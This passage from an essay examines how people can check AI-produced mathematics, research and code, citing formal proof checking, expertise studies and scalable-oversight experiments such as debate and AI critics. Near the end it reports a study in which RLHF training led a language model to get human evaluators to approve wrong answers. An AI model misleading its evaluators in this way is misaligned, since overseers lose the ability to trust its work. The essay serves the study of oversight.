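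A critic made a similar comparison in a dispute over physics. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a sound mathematical object, and described this as part of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. When the Lean code came out, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the problem's official description specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that the code establishes, unless other techniques also establish further properties. This is one critic's reading. If he is right, a sentence on page 12 of the description was enough to undercut OpenAI's claim, and the objection was far easier to make than the proof.

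The proof in a paper can also differ from the proof in the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the proof in its paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem can then be true while the published argument for it remains unchecked. This is enough for someone who only wants to use the theorem, but it gives less protection to someone who hopes to learn the method from the paper.

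Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result. Translating a mathematical text faithfully into code requires resolving its ambiguities, and in the worst case this is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). No program can therefore guarantee a faithful translation of every text, so checking the translation cannot be fully automatic. Because this is a worst-case result, ordinary theorems need not be hard to translate, and mathematicians translate them every day.

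### The papers without a certificate

People had to check the rest of the release themselves. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Xena notes that none of the three had been formalized. Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

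People can judge informal proofs in some conditions. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an AI system from Google DeepMind wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical language, and graders officially certified its score of 35 out of 42, a gold-medal standard. But olympiad graders know that each problem has a solution, and usually know several solutions. Research is harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a challenge named First Proof and warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". After such review, OpenAI considered at least five of its attempts likely to be correct, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts had judged one of the submissions OpenAI had been confident in to be wrong.

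The share of false results also depends on how many problems the model fails to solve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the October manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 350 of them and produced a convincing but false proof for just 1 percent of the other 3,650. That would add about 37 false results, so nearly one result in ten would be wrong. A formal check would remove all 37. Without one, a referee has to find them among sound proofs that look just as good.

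Few people are qualified to judge such work. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that another senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

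Some critics think formal checking would not be enough even if it covered everything. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and generalizing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to the October release, which they call pollution because it uses up the limited attention of the people who would have to digest it. They are right about attention, but a theorem can be true even if nobody understands it, and a reviewer who only has to say whether it is true can rely on the kernel. The objection is stronger for programs, since somebody may have to repair them.

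### Research that no computer can certify

Most research outside pure mathematics has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies. The team gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. When the team repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

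Code can work without the experiment answering the question that prompted it. The original authors could judge this because they had already tackled the same question, so they were reviewing work they could have done at least as well. Their success doesn't show how well they would judge the work of an agent better than themselves. They may also have favoured their own approach, and a fairer test would mix in other people's attempts and hide who wrote each one. Two rejections are little evidence of how often agents fail at research, but they are a useful contrast with the mathematics, where the kernel's result doesn't depend on the skill or preferences of whoever runs it.

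### Knowing a field without working in it

People have always judged things they could not do themselves. A good restaurant critic may be a mediocre cook. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans account for this by distinguishing contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, fluency in how its practitioners talk and reason. A person can acquire interactional expertise alone by spending years talking with people who do the work.

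Collins tested the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing any of their physics. He and a physicist in the field answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers then tried to tell which answers were the physicist's. Seven could not decide, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

This is somewhat encouraging for reviewers, but the test measured how well Collins could discuss established physics, which is different from finding the flaw in a new result. He also learned from people who did the work. If agents write nearly all the code in some field, a future reviewer may have few practitioners to learn from, and conversations with the agent would make her fluent in the reasoning she is supposed to check.

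Collins and Evans also argued that experts can reliably judge only people who know less than they do, which they called downward discrimination. Someone judging upward can't easily tell a brilliant step from a mistake, because both look strange. In a small example from the ACS article, the author asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the high-profile results from OpenAI's unreleased model, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". A reader can't tell from that verdict alone whether ChatGPT found a real error or failed to follow a correct argument.

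Short checks are an exception to this rule. A schoolchild can check the best factoring program's answer by multiplying the factors. When someone reports a specific fault, the reviewer can test that claim regardless of their relative abilities. People may therefore be able to judge work better than any they could produce by replacing the question "is this good?" with smaller questions that they can answer.

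### Judging with an AI system's help

AI systems might produce those smaller questions. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In an early experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering difficult exam questions and questions about long texts they had no time to read. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. Gan and Gan observe that researchers doing this kind of work take people's ability as given and don't study how regular assistance affects it.

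Akbir Khan and colleagues tried a more adversarial method in 2024, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two AI systems argued for different answers to a question about a story, and a person who had not read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without any help. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine, so judges didn't have to take everything on trust. But these judges lacked only information, and could have answered the question themselves after an hour with the story. A reviewer may be unable to follow a program even with every line in front of her.

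*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, from 2025, tested whether debate helps people who already have opinions judge factual claims about Covid-19. Participants talked either to one AI adviser or to two that argued opposite sides. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points over a single adviser. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views but only 5 for sceptics, whose starting beliefs were most often wrong. A reviewer who has already decided that a program looks fine may be similarly hard to persuade.

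How well people judge also depends on the form of help they get. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, another paper from 2025, people checked facts in AI-written answers with an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper by Nat McAleese and colleagues, found a comparable division of labour in programming. People working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The critic was better at finding possible bugs, and people helped by confirming or dismissing them, which is easier.

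AI can also make judging harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which further trains a model on human approval. The training did not make the model better at its tasks, but it raised the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. Evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer, which probably made them easier to mislead. The experiment still gives some support to the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues described but did not measure.

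### Does it matter whether the reviewer could have done the work?

If AI becomes better than everyone at writing programs, one might conclude that reviewers no longer need to be able to write them. Losing that skill through disuse would then be no more worrying than most people being unable to work out square roots by hand. One could equally conclude that reviewers will have to trust the AI.

The mathematics release supports much of the first conclusion. People checked results they could not have produced, with the kernel doing most of the checking. But they needed knowledge of the subject, such as what Lech's conjecture covers, to notice the faults they found in the formal statements. Most people with this knowledge have spent years proving theorems of their own. Collins's experience suggests that some of it can come from conversation, but nobody seems to have tested whether a person trained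 only to read formal statements would notice the same faults. The evidence from programming is mixed too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the more experienced participants caught more silent defects, but experience made no detectable difference to how well they judged assertions.

The second conclusion is most plausible when AI supplies the check as well as the work. Suppose one agent writes the payments program, a second writes the formal statement and the proof, and a third explains the statement to the reviewer in plain English. The kernel has checked that the proof establishes the statement, but only AI systems have checked that the statement matches what the business wants and that the explanation is accurate. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a Lean-checked claim is basically an appeal to authority.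 He is right, but independent programmers can inspect a small kernel with fixed rules and write their own version of it, which they can't do with the third agent's explanation.

An experiment could distinguish between the two conclusions. The same reviewers would judge work from a series of increasingly capable models, on tasks whose answers the researchers know. Half would have experience producing such work, and half would have trained only in checking it. If production skill is irrelevant, both halves should do equally well wherever a short check exists. If dependence is the greater danger, reviewers should approve a larger share of wrong answers as the models improve, even with AI critics to help them. Wen and colleagues' result points towards the second outcome, but their model had become better at winning its evaluators' approval rather than at the work itself.

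To limit the dependence, Bainbridge proposed that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and criteria they can follow, even when these are not the most efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision can't trace the steps behind it to see how far he agrees. A reviewer can likewise insist that every payment pass through the numbered database, and reject a faster program that she can't check. What reviewers give up depends on the work. Each payment may take a few milliseconds longer, but a mathematician who accepted only arguments she could follow would have to do without the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis.
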